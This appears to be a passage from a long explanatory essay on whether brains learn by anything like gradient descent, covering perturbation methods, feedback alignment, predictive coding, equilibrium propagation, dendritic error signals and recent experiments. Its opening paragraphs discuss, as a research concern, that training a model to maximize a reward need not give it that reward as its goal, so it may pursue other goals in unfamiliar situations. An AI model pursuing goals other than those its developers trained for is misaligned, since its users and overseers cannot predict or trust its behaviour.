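The debate resumed in 2026 with *The evolution argument sucks*, which argues that no genome could reliably produce adults who want something as abstract as genetic fitness, whatever their upbringing. It concludes that evolution's failure to produce such adults is very weak evidence about gradient descent, which sets a model's weights directly. The evidence would be stronger if developers chose only the architecture and a few training settings and hoped the model would develop the right goals.

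One commenter replied that the underlying argument doesn't need evolution. Training a complicated system to score well doesn't determine how it achieves the score, so we can't be confident about what it will do in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes had made a related point to CuriousApe11, that a model trained to maximise a reward won't necessarily have that reward as its goal. The 2026 essay accepts a weak version of the claim, that a selection process can produce something with goals other than the one it was selected for.

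Another commenter preferred to compare the rewards a person's brain produces with the person's eventual values. These also differ, since many people avoid heroin because they expect it to be rewarding. But the gap looks much smaller than the one between reproduction and what people want, so Pope's comparison makes the argument less alarming but doesn't refute it.

*Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* also points out that the human brain sometimes rewards cruelty and cheating, and people can't easily change that, whereas AI developers choose what to reward. Developers therefore have more control than a parent does, but like breeders, they can select only on what they can see. The essay and *The evolution argument sucks* both conclude that studying trained models directly is more informative than any of these analogies.

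## Whether the brain's learning rules approximate gradients

Byrnes and Pope compare a training run to one person's learning, and the comparison would be closer if brains learned by something like gradient descent. Neurons pass signals through synapses, and learning changes the strength of those synapses, so a synapse's strength plays much the same role as a weight in an artificial network. But nobody knows how the brain determines which synapses to change after a success or a failure, which is called the credit-assignment problem.

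### What it would mean to follow a gradient

Suppose strengthening either of two synapses would raise an animal's error, with a slope of 3 for the first and 1 for the second. The steepest way to reduce the error is to weaken both, the first three times as much as the second. Weakening the first by a tiny amount and strengthening the second by twice that amount also reduces the error, even though this direction is 82° away from the steepest one.

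García Fernández and colleagues mention researchers who describe the whole search for adaptive changes in the brain as a search for ways to approximate gradients. Those researchers are almost certainly right in a weak sense, because any learning that works through small changes must point at least slightly downhill to improve performance. The more informative questions are how close the average change comes to the steepest direction and which objective it improves. An animal could be learning to get food, to predict the next sound, or both. Some simple learning rules follow the gradient of an objective that has nothing to do with success, such as how much a neuron's output varies.

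Whether each neuron receives its own error signal is a separate question from whether the learning rule follows a gradient. A rule can follow the gradient on average even if all neurons share a single reward signal, and a neuron can receive its own signal that isn't a gradient of anything. Evidence of neuron-specific signals is therefore not yet evidence of gradients. Even if the brain does follow gradients, it may not use backpropagation, which is only one way to calculate them.

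### One signal for every neuron

When a reward is better or worse than expected, some neurons change how much dopamine they release. The dopamine reaches many neurons at once across large areas of the brain, whether or not they contributed to the result.

A shared signal can still guide changes in individual synapses if each one fluctuates at random. In *weight perturbation*, an evolution strategy with one noisy copy at a time, every synapse briefly becomes a little stronger or weaker. Its strength then shifts in the same direction if the error fell and in the opposite direction if the error rose.

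In *node perturbation*, the noise affects the activity of whole neurons. The change in a synapse is then

Δw = −(η/σ²)(E′ − E)ξx,

where E′ − E is the change in error that the noise caused, ξ is the noise in the receiving neuron, x is the input through the synapse, σ² is the variance of the noise and η is the learning rate. Suppose noise happens to make a neuron slightly more active and the error falls. The neuron then strengthens the synapses that were active at that moment, so the same input will make it more active next time. A synapse with an input of 2 changes twice as much as one with an input of 1, and a silent synapse doesn't change.

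*Biologically plausible learning in recurrent neural networks reproduces neural dynamics* explains why the rule uses the noise rather than the neuron's total activity. If a neuron usually fires 20 times a second and noise raises this to 21, multiplying the reward by 21 mostly reinforces what the neuron was already doing. Subtracting the expected reward for each type of trial removes this problem on average but leaves a lot of random variation.

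Werfel, Xie and Seung, in *Learning curves for stochastic gradient descent in linear feedforward networks*, worked out how much speed a shared signal costs. They studied a single layer of weights connecting N inputs to M outputs, which had to learn to imitate another network of the same shape. With the best learning rate for each method, every example multiplies the average error by about

- 1 − 1/N for gradient descent
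- 1 − 1/(MN) for node perturbation
- 1 − 1/(MN²) for weight perturbation.

With 1,000 inputs and 100 outputs, this gives:

| Method | Random numbers drawn per example | Examples needed to cut the error to 37% |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | none | 1,000 |
| Node perturbation | 100 | 100,000 |
| Weight perturbation | 100,000 | 100 million |

Each perturbation method is slower than gradient descent by a factor equal to the number of random numbers it draws.

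Werfel and colleagues found that all three methods learn equally fast if the learning rate is tiny. The random sideways movements then have almost no effect on the error. But the speeds match only because gradient descent has slowed to the pace of weight perturbation.

They also describe their task as a kind of worst case, since the inputs vary equally in every direction. Node perturbation can nearly match gradient descent if there are few outputs, however many inputs there are. Paul Züge and colleagues later found that weight perturbation can equal or beat node perturbation when trials are long and the task has few important dimensions.

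*Approaching Backpropagation Accuracy with Weight Perturbation on MNIST* (Inoue, 2026) measures how much training weight perturbation needs on a standard test, recognising handwritten digits. The network has one hidden layer and about 80,000 weights. After ten passes through the 60,000 training images, weight perturbation reached 90.2% accuracy and backpropagation 97.4%. Weight perturbation eventually reached about 97%, close to backpropagation's best result of 97.5–98%. In one run, reaching 96.8% took 450,000 updates with 4,000 images each, or 1.8 billion image presentations.

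At one image per second without a break, that would take 57 years, while ten passes would take a week. With five hidden layers, weight perturbation reached only 73.1% after ten passes, and a longer run with the same batch size as the 57-year run improved for a while and then collapsed.

So it seems unlikely that a person's cortex learns everything from a single broadcast signal, but smaller circuits might learn this way. García Fernández and colleagues describe models in which random activity and a shared reward explain how birds learn their songs. In their view, the brain's noise helps it learn. Synapses release neurotransmitter unreliably, which provides the random trials. An *eligibility trace*, a temporary chemical mark on a recently active synapse, then lets a later reward change the right synapses.

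### The objections to backpropagation

Francis Crick argued in 1989 that backpropagation was unrealistic as a theory of the brain. The two-weight network from the section on evaluations illustrates the difficulties. Its weights were 3 and 0.5, and it turned an input of 2 into an output of 3 when the correct answer was 1. The slope for the first weight was 4 × 0.5 × 2, where 0.5 is the second weight.

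A synapse transmits in one direction, so the error would have to travel back through another synapse that also had a strength of 0.5. The two strengths would have to stay equal as learning changed them. Computer scientists call this the *weight transport problem*.

Timing is also a problem, because backpropagation has separate forward and backward phases. In *Dendritic structure enables powerful plasticity*, von Hünerbein, Benitez and colleagues (2026) point out that by the time an error reached a real neuron, it might no longer match the neuron's activity. For sequences such as speech, standard backpropagation also replays the whole sequence in reverse.

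A further objection is that errors can be positive or negative, but a neuron's firing rate can't be negative. Errors that travelled through the same neurons as ordinary signals would also disturb those neurons' activity, whereas a computer keeps errors and signals separate.

These objections apply to a literal copy of the algorithm, but since the 1980s theorists have proposed several ways for neurons to get a similar result.

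### Sending errors back through different weights

Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues showed in 2016 that the backward weights needn't match the forward ones. Their method, *feedback alignment*, sends errors back through fixed random weights. If the backward weight in the two-weight network is 0.8 and the forward one is 0.5, the signal for the first weight is 4 × 0.8 × 2 = 6.4 instead of 4, so that weight moves in the right direction but too far. If the backward weight were −0.3, it would move the wrong way.

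Feedback alignment works because the forward weights gradually adapt to the backward ones. Call the forward weights w₁ and w₂ and the backward weight b. If both forward weights start near zero and change in small steps, the learning rule keeps

b × w₂ = w₁²/2.

The right-hand side can't be negative, so w₂ takes on the same sign as b, which gives the error signal the correct sign. In larger networks the alignment is only partial. *Reconstructing Backpropagation from Forward Fluctuations in Noise-modulated Neural Networks* (Ikemoto, 2026) therefore classes feedback alignment with the methods that deviate from the true gradient, and adds that such methods rarely perform as well as backpropagation.

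Backward weights can learn to match the forward weights. In the Kolen–Pollack method, each forward weight and its backward partner change by the same amount at every step, and both decay slightly. If the decay is 1% per step, less than 1% of the original difference remains after 500 steps. A *weight mirror* sends noise through the network and measures how strongly each neuron's noise affects the neurons in the next layer, which reveals the forward weights. Both methods converge on the true gradient. Ikemoto objects that they need an extra process outside normal activity, and avoids this by using artificial neurons that fire only because of noise, so the measurement needs no separate process. On part of the handwritten digits dataset, networks trained this way with up to four hidden layers came within two percentage points of backpropagation.

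Feedback alignment normally still has separate forward and backward phases. In *Does Feedback Alignment Work at Biological Timescales?*, Bacvanski, Ziyin and Poggio (2025) let activity, errors and weights all change continuously, with backward weights that also learn. A synapse changes usefully only while an input and its own error are present together. If an image lasts for a time T and its error arrives with a delay Δ, the useful change is proportional to

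T − |Δ|,

or zero if the delay is longer than the image. For an image lasting 100 milliseconds and a delay of 40, the useful change is 60% of the maximum. In the other 40 milliseconds, the network pairs the error with the wrong image. When the delay was as long as the image, accuracy on shrunken pictures of digits fell to about 10%, which is chance.

If errors travel back one layer at a time, the delays add up in deep networks, so Bacvanski and colleagues had to show each input for longer. Real synapses with eligibility traces may tolerate errors that arrive late better than this model does, but they wouldn't tolerate errors that arrive early.

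### Letting the activity settle

In *predictive coding*, each layer predicts the activity of the next, and separate error neurons hold the difference between predicted and actual activity. When the correct output is known, the output neurons take on that value, and the hidden neurons adjust their activity to minimise the total squared error. Each synapse then changes in proportion to the error on one side times the activity on the other.

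In the two-weight network, the hidden neuron starts at 6, which makes the predicted output 3. When the output is then fixed at 1, the neuron settles at 5.2, between the 6 that matches the input and the 2 that would predict the output perfectly. This leaves errors of −0.8 at the hidden neuron and −1.6 at the output, which are 80% of the −1 and −2 that backpropagation would give. The resulting change in the two weights points about 1.4° away from the true gradient.

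If the correct answer pulled only weakly on the output, the hidden activity would hardly change and the two directions would be almost the same. This also holds in larger networks, where the mismatch can otherwise be much bigger. The hidden error is the output error times 0.5, so predictive coding still needs matching forward and backward weights. A local rule can keep them matched, since both synapses link the same pair of neurons and can change together. Signed errors are still a problem, and some versions use separate neurons for positive and negative errors.

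*Equilibrium propagation*, which Benjamin Scellier and Yoshua Bengio introduced in 2017, needs no error neurons. Connections run both ways with equal strength. The network first settles into a steady state with the input alone, then settles again with its output pulled slightly towards the correct answer. Suppose a sending neuron's activity stays at 0.8 while a receiving neuron's rises from 0.50 to 0.52. Their product increases from 0.400 to 0.416, and the synapse strengthens in proportion to the difference. All the activities are positive, and the error exists only as the change between the two states.

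This rule gives the true gradient as the pull on the output approaches zero. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (Al Mubasher and Awad, 2026) describes it as exact only under its defining conditions or limits. The connections must be equal in both directions, and the network must settle fully each time, which takes longer than a single pass. The synapse must also compare two states that occur at different times.

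### Errors in dendrites

Pyramidal neurons, the main excitatory neurons of the cortex, receive signals through long branches called *dendrites*. Input from the senses and lower brain areas mostly arrives near the cell body, while feedback from higher areas mostly arrives on the apical dendrites, which extend towards the surface of the brain. The voltage in a dendrite can rise or fall, so it could represent a positive or negative error. The cell body could continue its ordinary activity at the same time, so learning would not need separate phases.

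Von Hünerbein and colleagues divide models of this kind according to whether any part of the neuron holds the error. In a model by Robert Urbanczik and Walter Senn, no part does. The dendrite predicts how fast the cell body will fire, and each of its synapses changes in proportion to

(actual firing − predicted firing) × input.

If a teaching signal makes the cell fire at a rate of 12 when the dendrite predicts 10, the active synapses strengthen until the prediction matches the firing rate. In other models, inhibitory neurons learn to cancel the feedback that an apical dendrite would normally receive, so only the unexpected part remains. An experimenter could in principle measure that part directly.

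To train many layers, these models need to pass errors down from one layer to the one below:

e = r′ · Wᵀe↑.

Here e↑ is the list of errors in the layer above, Wᵀ is the set of forward weights used in reverse, and r′ measures how strongly each neuron's output responds to its input. Relying on Wᵀ raises the weight transport problem, so a dendritic model also needs a way to learn the backward weights.

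| Method | What guides a neuron's changes | When the change matches the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| Node or weight perturbation | Its own noise and a shared score | On average, if the noise is small |
| Feedback alignment | Its own error, through random weights | Usually only roughly |
| Kolen–Pollack, weight mirrors | Its own error, through learned weights | Once the backward weights match |
| Predictive coding | Errors in local predictions | If the correct answer barely shifts the activity |
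| Equilibrium propagation | The change between two settled states | With equal two-way weights and a vanishing pull |
| Errors in dendrites | The voltage or prediction in a dendrite | If backward weights match and dendrites isolate the error |

Every method below the first row gives each neuron its own signal, and feedback alignment shows that this signal can differ substantially from the gradient.

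### Mice that controlled a few of their own neurons

Neuron-specific signals are hard to look for because nobody knows what most neurons contribute to a task. Mark Harnett's group at MIT solved this by choosing those contributions itself. Francioni, Tang and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Vectorized instructive signals in cortical dendrites during a brain-computer interface task*, which *Nature* published in February 2026.

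The researchers picked eight or ten pyramidal neurons in each of six mice and divided them randomly into two equal groups. A computer measured the average activity of each group and used the difference to rotate a striped pattern on a screen. Activity in one group turned the stripes towards a target angle, and activity in the other turned them away. A mouse had 28 seconds to reach the target and earn a drop of sugar water. At first, the threshold for reaching the target was low enough for ordinary activity to succeed about half the time. From the ninth day, the mice succeeded more than 75% of the time on average, mainly because the neurons that turned the stripes away became less active.

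This kind of learning doesn't require neuron-specific signals. Ten neurons can learn fairly quickly from a shared reward, and a model based on node perturbation had already explained the results of an earlier, similar experiment. So Francioni and colleagues also recorded each neuron's activity in two places, near the cell body and further out along its apical dendrite. They predicted the size of the dendritic signal from the activity near the cell body, then checked whether the actual signal was larger or smaller.

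In all six mice, when the error was falling, dendritic signals were relatively large in the neurons that helped and relatively small in those that hindered, and the pattern reversed when the error was rising. A single broadcast signal should have affected both groups in the same way.

In other mice, they used light to activate inhibitory neurons that act on the apical dendrites. The opposite signals disappeared and the mice didn't learn the task. This suggests that the dendritic signals are necessary for learning, but the inhibition also made the neurons less active and removed information about rewards, either of which may have prevented learning.

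The experiment is strong evidence of neuron-specific signals but weaker evidence of gradients. Every neuron in a group had the same effect on the stripes, so the true slopes differed only in sign. If one neuron had turned the stripes twice as far as another, experimenters could have tested whether its dendritic signal was also twice as large. Neighbouring neurons that didn't control the stripes showed similar signals if their activity correlated with a controlling neuron's. Their direct slopes were zero, although they may have affected the stripes indirectly by exciting the controlling neurons.

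The signals also tracked whether the error was rising or falling, whereas standard backpropagation would send the error itself. Francioni and colleagues say their data could also fit *target propagation*, in which higher layers send lower ones a desired activity instead of an error. They don't know where the signals come from or whether they pass from layer to layer. The signals could be part of the brain's moment-to-moment activity rather than instructions for changing synapses.

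Harnett told MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences that learning from broadcast chemicals such as dopamine works but is inefficient. The brain may well use this kind of learning alongside another kind.

### Looking for gradients in brain scans

Artificial vision networks and human brains process images in a similar order. Early layers of a network best predict activity in the areas that first receive signals from the eyes, and later layers best predict activity in higher areas. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (Raugel, Seitzer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether gradients show a similar correspondence.

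Raugel and colleagues ran images through a vision model called DINOv3, computed the gradients at each of 12 layers, and tried to predict brain recordings from them. The recordings came from two existing datasets. In one, eight people each viewed about 10,000 photographs in an fMRI scanner, which tracks blood flow to show where activity occurs. In the other, four people viewed 22,500 images while magnetoencephalography (MEG) recorded the timing of their brain activity from its magnetic fields. The researchers repeated the main comparison with seven other models.

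If the brain sent errors backwards through its visual areas, a model's gradients should predict brain activity, but at later times than the model's ordinary activity does. The gradients should also match higher areas before lower ones.

The gradients predicted brain activity and improved on predictions from the model's ordinary activity, especially in higher visual areas and between 0.5 and 1.7 seconds after an image appeared. However, the gradients of all 12 layers matched the brain best at the same moment, rather than in a wave moving backwards through the layers. The last layer's ordinary activity also matched the brain best at that moment.

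The locations didn't fit either. For ordinary activity, areas further from the primary visual cortex tended to match later layers, with a correlation of 0.35. For gradients the correlation was −0.27, so the order was, if anything, reversed.

This counts against the simplest form of biological backpropagation, in which separate waves of activity carry errors down the same hierarchy, but it is much weaker evidence against gradient-based learning in general. The people in the scanners were looking at photographs and may not have been learning much about vision. The gradients also depend on the model's objective, so a brain with a different objective would have different gradients even if it used the same algorithm. Neither type of scanner can detect changes in single synapses or distinguish a dendrite from its cell body. If the error is a small difference between two states of the same neurons,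 as in equilibrium propagation, this method could easily miss it.

The successful prediction also does not show that the brain computes gradients. A model's gradient for an image contains information about what is in the image and how unusual it is, and the brain may respond to those things for other reasons.

### Different rules within one neuron

Experiments on individual synapses provide more direct evidence about the learning rules. In 2025 William Wright, Nathan Hedrick and Takaki Komiyama tracked synapses in the motor cortex of mice that were learning a movement. Synapses on the apical dendrites tended to strengthen when nearby synapses were active at the same time. Synapses on the basal dendrites, which are near the cell body, tended to strengthen when they were active as the neuron fired. Preventing neurons from firing reduced the strengthening of the basal synapses but didn't affect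 the apical ones.

A single neuron can therefore use at least two learning rules at once, whereas a network trained by backpropagation normally applies the same rule to every weight. Having two rules fits theories in which different dendrites have different jobs, but neither rule obviously involves an error.

*Behavioural-timescale synaptic plasticity* looks even less like gradient descent. It is best understood in the hippocampus, where neurons called place cells are active only when an animal is in a particular location. A strong, sustained voltage in a place cell's distant dendrites triggers a large change in synapses that were active within a few seconds of it. A neuron that was silent in a location can start responding there after the animal passes through once.

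*This is how the Neocortex Learns* (O'Reilly, 2026) describes how input from the neighbouring entorhinal cortex causes this voltage and so acts as a training signal for the neuron's other inputs. Recent experiments have found a similar mechanism in pyramidal neurons of the neocortex, the large outer part of the brain, but the signal that triggers it there is still unclear.

The trigger is specific to individual neurons, but it can mark something worth remembering without measuring how a change in the neuron would affect performance. The changes are also far larger than a typical step of gradient descent. This may partly explain why people and animals can learn some things from a single experience, which fits Yudkowsky's remark that brains learn faster than gradient descent.

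### The case that the neocortex follows error gradients

O'Reilly thinks the neocortex approximates error gradients, and calls this conclusion deliberately provocative. A theory of how the neocortex learns must explain how learning could produce human-level intelligence, how known brain circuits carry it out, and how the chemistry of synapses makes it work. O'Reilly argues that only one theory currently does all three.

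In this theory, the brain makes a prediction and then receives the outcome about every 200 milliseconds. The pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, receives many weak signals from higher cortical areas, which together produce the prediction. It also receives a few very strong signals from lower areas, which arrive in bursts and replace the prediction with the outcome. The pulvinar sends first the prediction and then the outcome back to the cortex.

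If the outcome makes a neuron in a higher layer more active than the prediction did, that neuron slightly increases the activity of the lower neurons that feed into it, because connections run in both directions. The increase is larger for neurons with stronger connections, so the change in a lower neuron's activity between prediction and outcome is approximately its error gradient. O'Reilly published an early version of this method, which is closely related to equilibrium propagation, in 1996.

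Synapses would then need to strengthen when activity rises during a cycle and weaken when it falls. Jang, O'Reilly and two colleagues tested this in 2026 by stimulating pairs of connected neurons in brain tissue. The cycle had two halves of 100 milliseconds each, and they repeated it ten times.

| First half | Second half | Effect on the synapse |
|---|---|---|
| 25 spikes per second | 50 spikes per second | Strengthened |
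| 50 | 25 | Weakened |
| 25 | 25 | No lasting change |
| 50 | 50 | No lasting change |

The last row is a problem for simple *Hebbian* learning, in which a synapse strengthens whenever the neurons on both sides are active together. That condition had the most activity, yet the synapse didn't strengthen. The first two rows had the same total activity in a different order, but opposite effects. O'Reilly suggests that two enzymes compete to control the synapse, one responding to calcium quickly and the other slowly, so that the difference between them shows whether activity is rising.

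This is good evidence that synapses can respond to a change in activity, but the researchers imposed the activity themselves, and the result doesn't show that such changes carry error gradients in a living brain. Francioni and colleagues' finding differs from O'Reilly's theory, though the two sound similar. They found dendritic signals that depended on whether the error was rising or falling, whereas in O'Reilly's theory a rise or fall in activity represents the error.

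The theory avoids two of the usual difficulties. It needs no separate error neurons, for which O'Reilly sees little evidence. It also doesn't assume, as standard predictive coding does, that lower areas send only errors up to higher areas, which plainly contain information about what an animal is seeing. But the theory still depends on two-way connections that match well enough, and on prediction and outcome arriving in a regular rhythm.

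O'Reilly's argument from intelligence is the weakest of the three. O'Reilly reasons that the brain must approximate backpropagation because only backpropagation has produced powerful general learning. Al Mubasher and Awad point out that today's chips handle large batches of dense arithmetic well and sparse local updates badly. Backpropagation suits those chips, so its dominance doesn't show that it would work best in living tissue. A brain also starts with wiring that evolution has shaped, and methods that use only scores work much better from a good starting point. Still, nobody has trained a highly capable general model from scratch with a purely local rule, and any rival theory has to explain how brains learn without gradients.

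### The case for rules that don't calculate gradients

Unlike O'Reilly, García Fernández and colleagues think neuroscientists should worry less about finding a biological copy of backpropagation, because random variation and a global reward signal are already known to exist in the brain. This is an argument against calculating gradients, but perturbation methods still follow the gradient on average. The main difficulty with these methods is how long they take, as Werfel and colleagues' formulas and Inoue's figure of 57 years suggest.

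Hebbian learning is a more serious alternative, since a basic Hebbian synapse needs neither an error nor a reward. Networks with Hebbian synapses can store memories and find the main patterns in their input. O'Reilly dismisses such rules as unable to train many layers for a task, because they strengthen connections between neurons that tend to be active together, whether or not this helps with the task.

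*Convergence guarantees for forward gradient descent in the linear regression model* (2023) cites a proof that, under certain conditions, Hebbian learning in excitatory neurons amounts to a zeroth-order optimisation method. A rule that looks Hebbian at a single synapse can therefore follow a gradient on average across the network.

Combining learning rules could make a shared reward much more practical. Inoue describes networks whose hidden layers learn features by a Hebbian rule, while the final layer combines Hebbian learning with weight perturbation. In a network shaped like the one in the digit experiment, the noisy reward would then train only about 1,000 weights instead of 80,000. However, nothing directs the hidden layers towards features useful for the task.

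O'Reilly instead proposes that the neocortex slowly learns general features from prediction errors, while behavioural-timescale plasticity quickly connects those features to whatever the animal needs at the moment. Dopamine and eligibility traces would let the brain learn from delayed rewards, particularly in the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain that help select actions. On this account, error gradients would shape much of what a person knows about the world, but a new place or a sudden reward could change behaviour without them.
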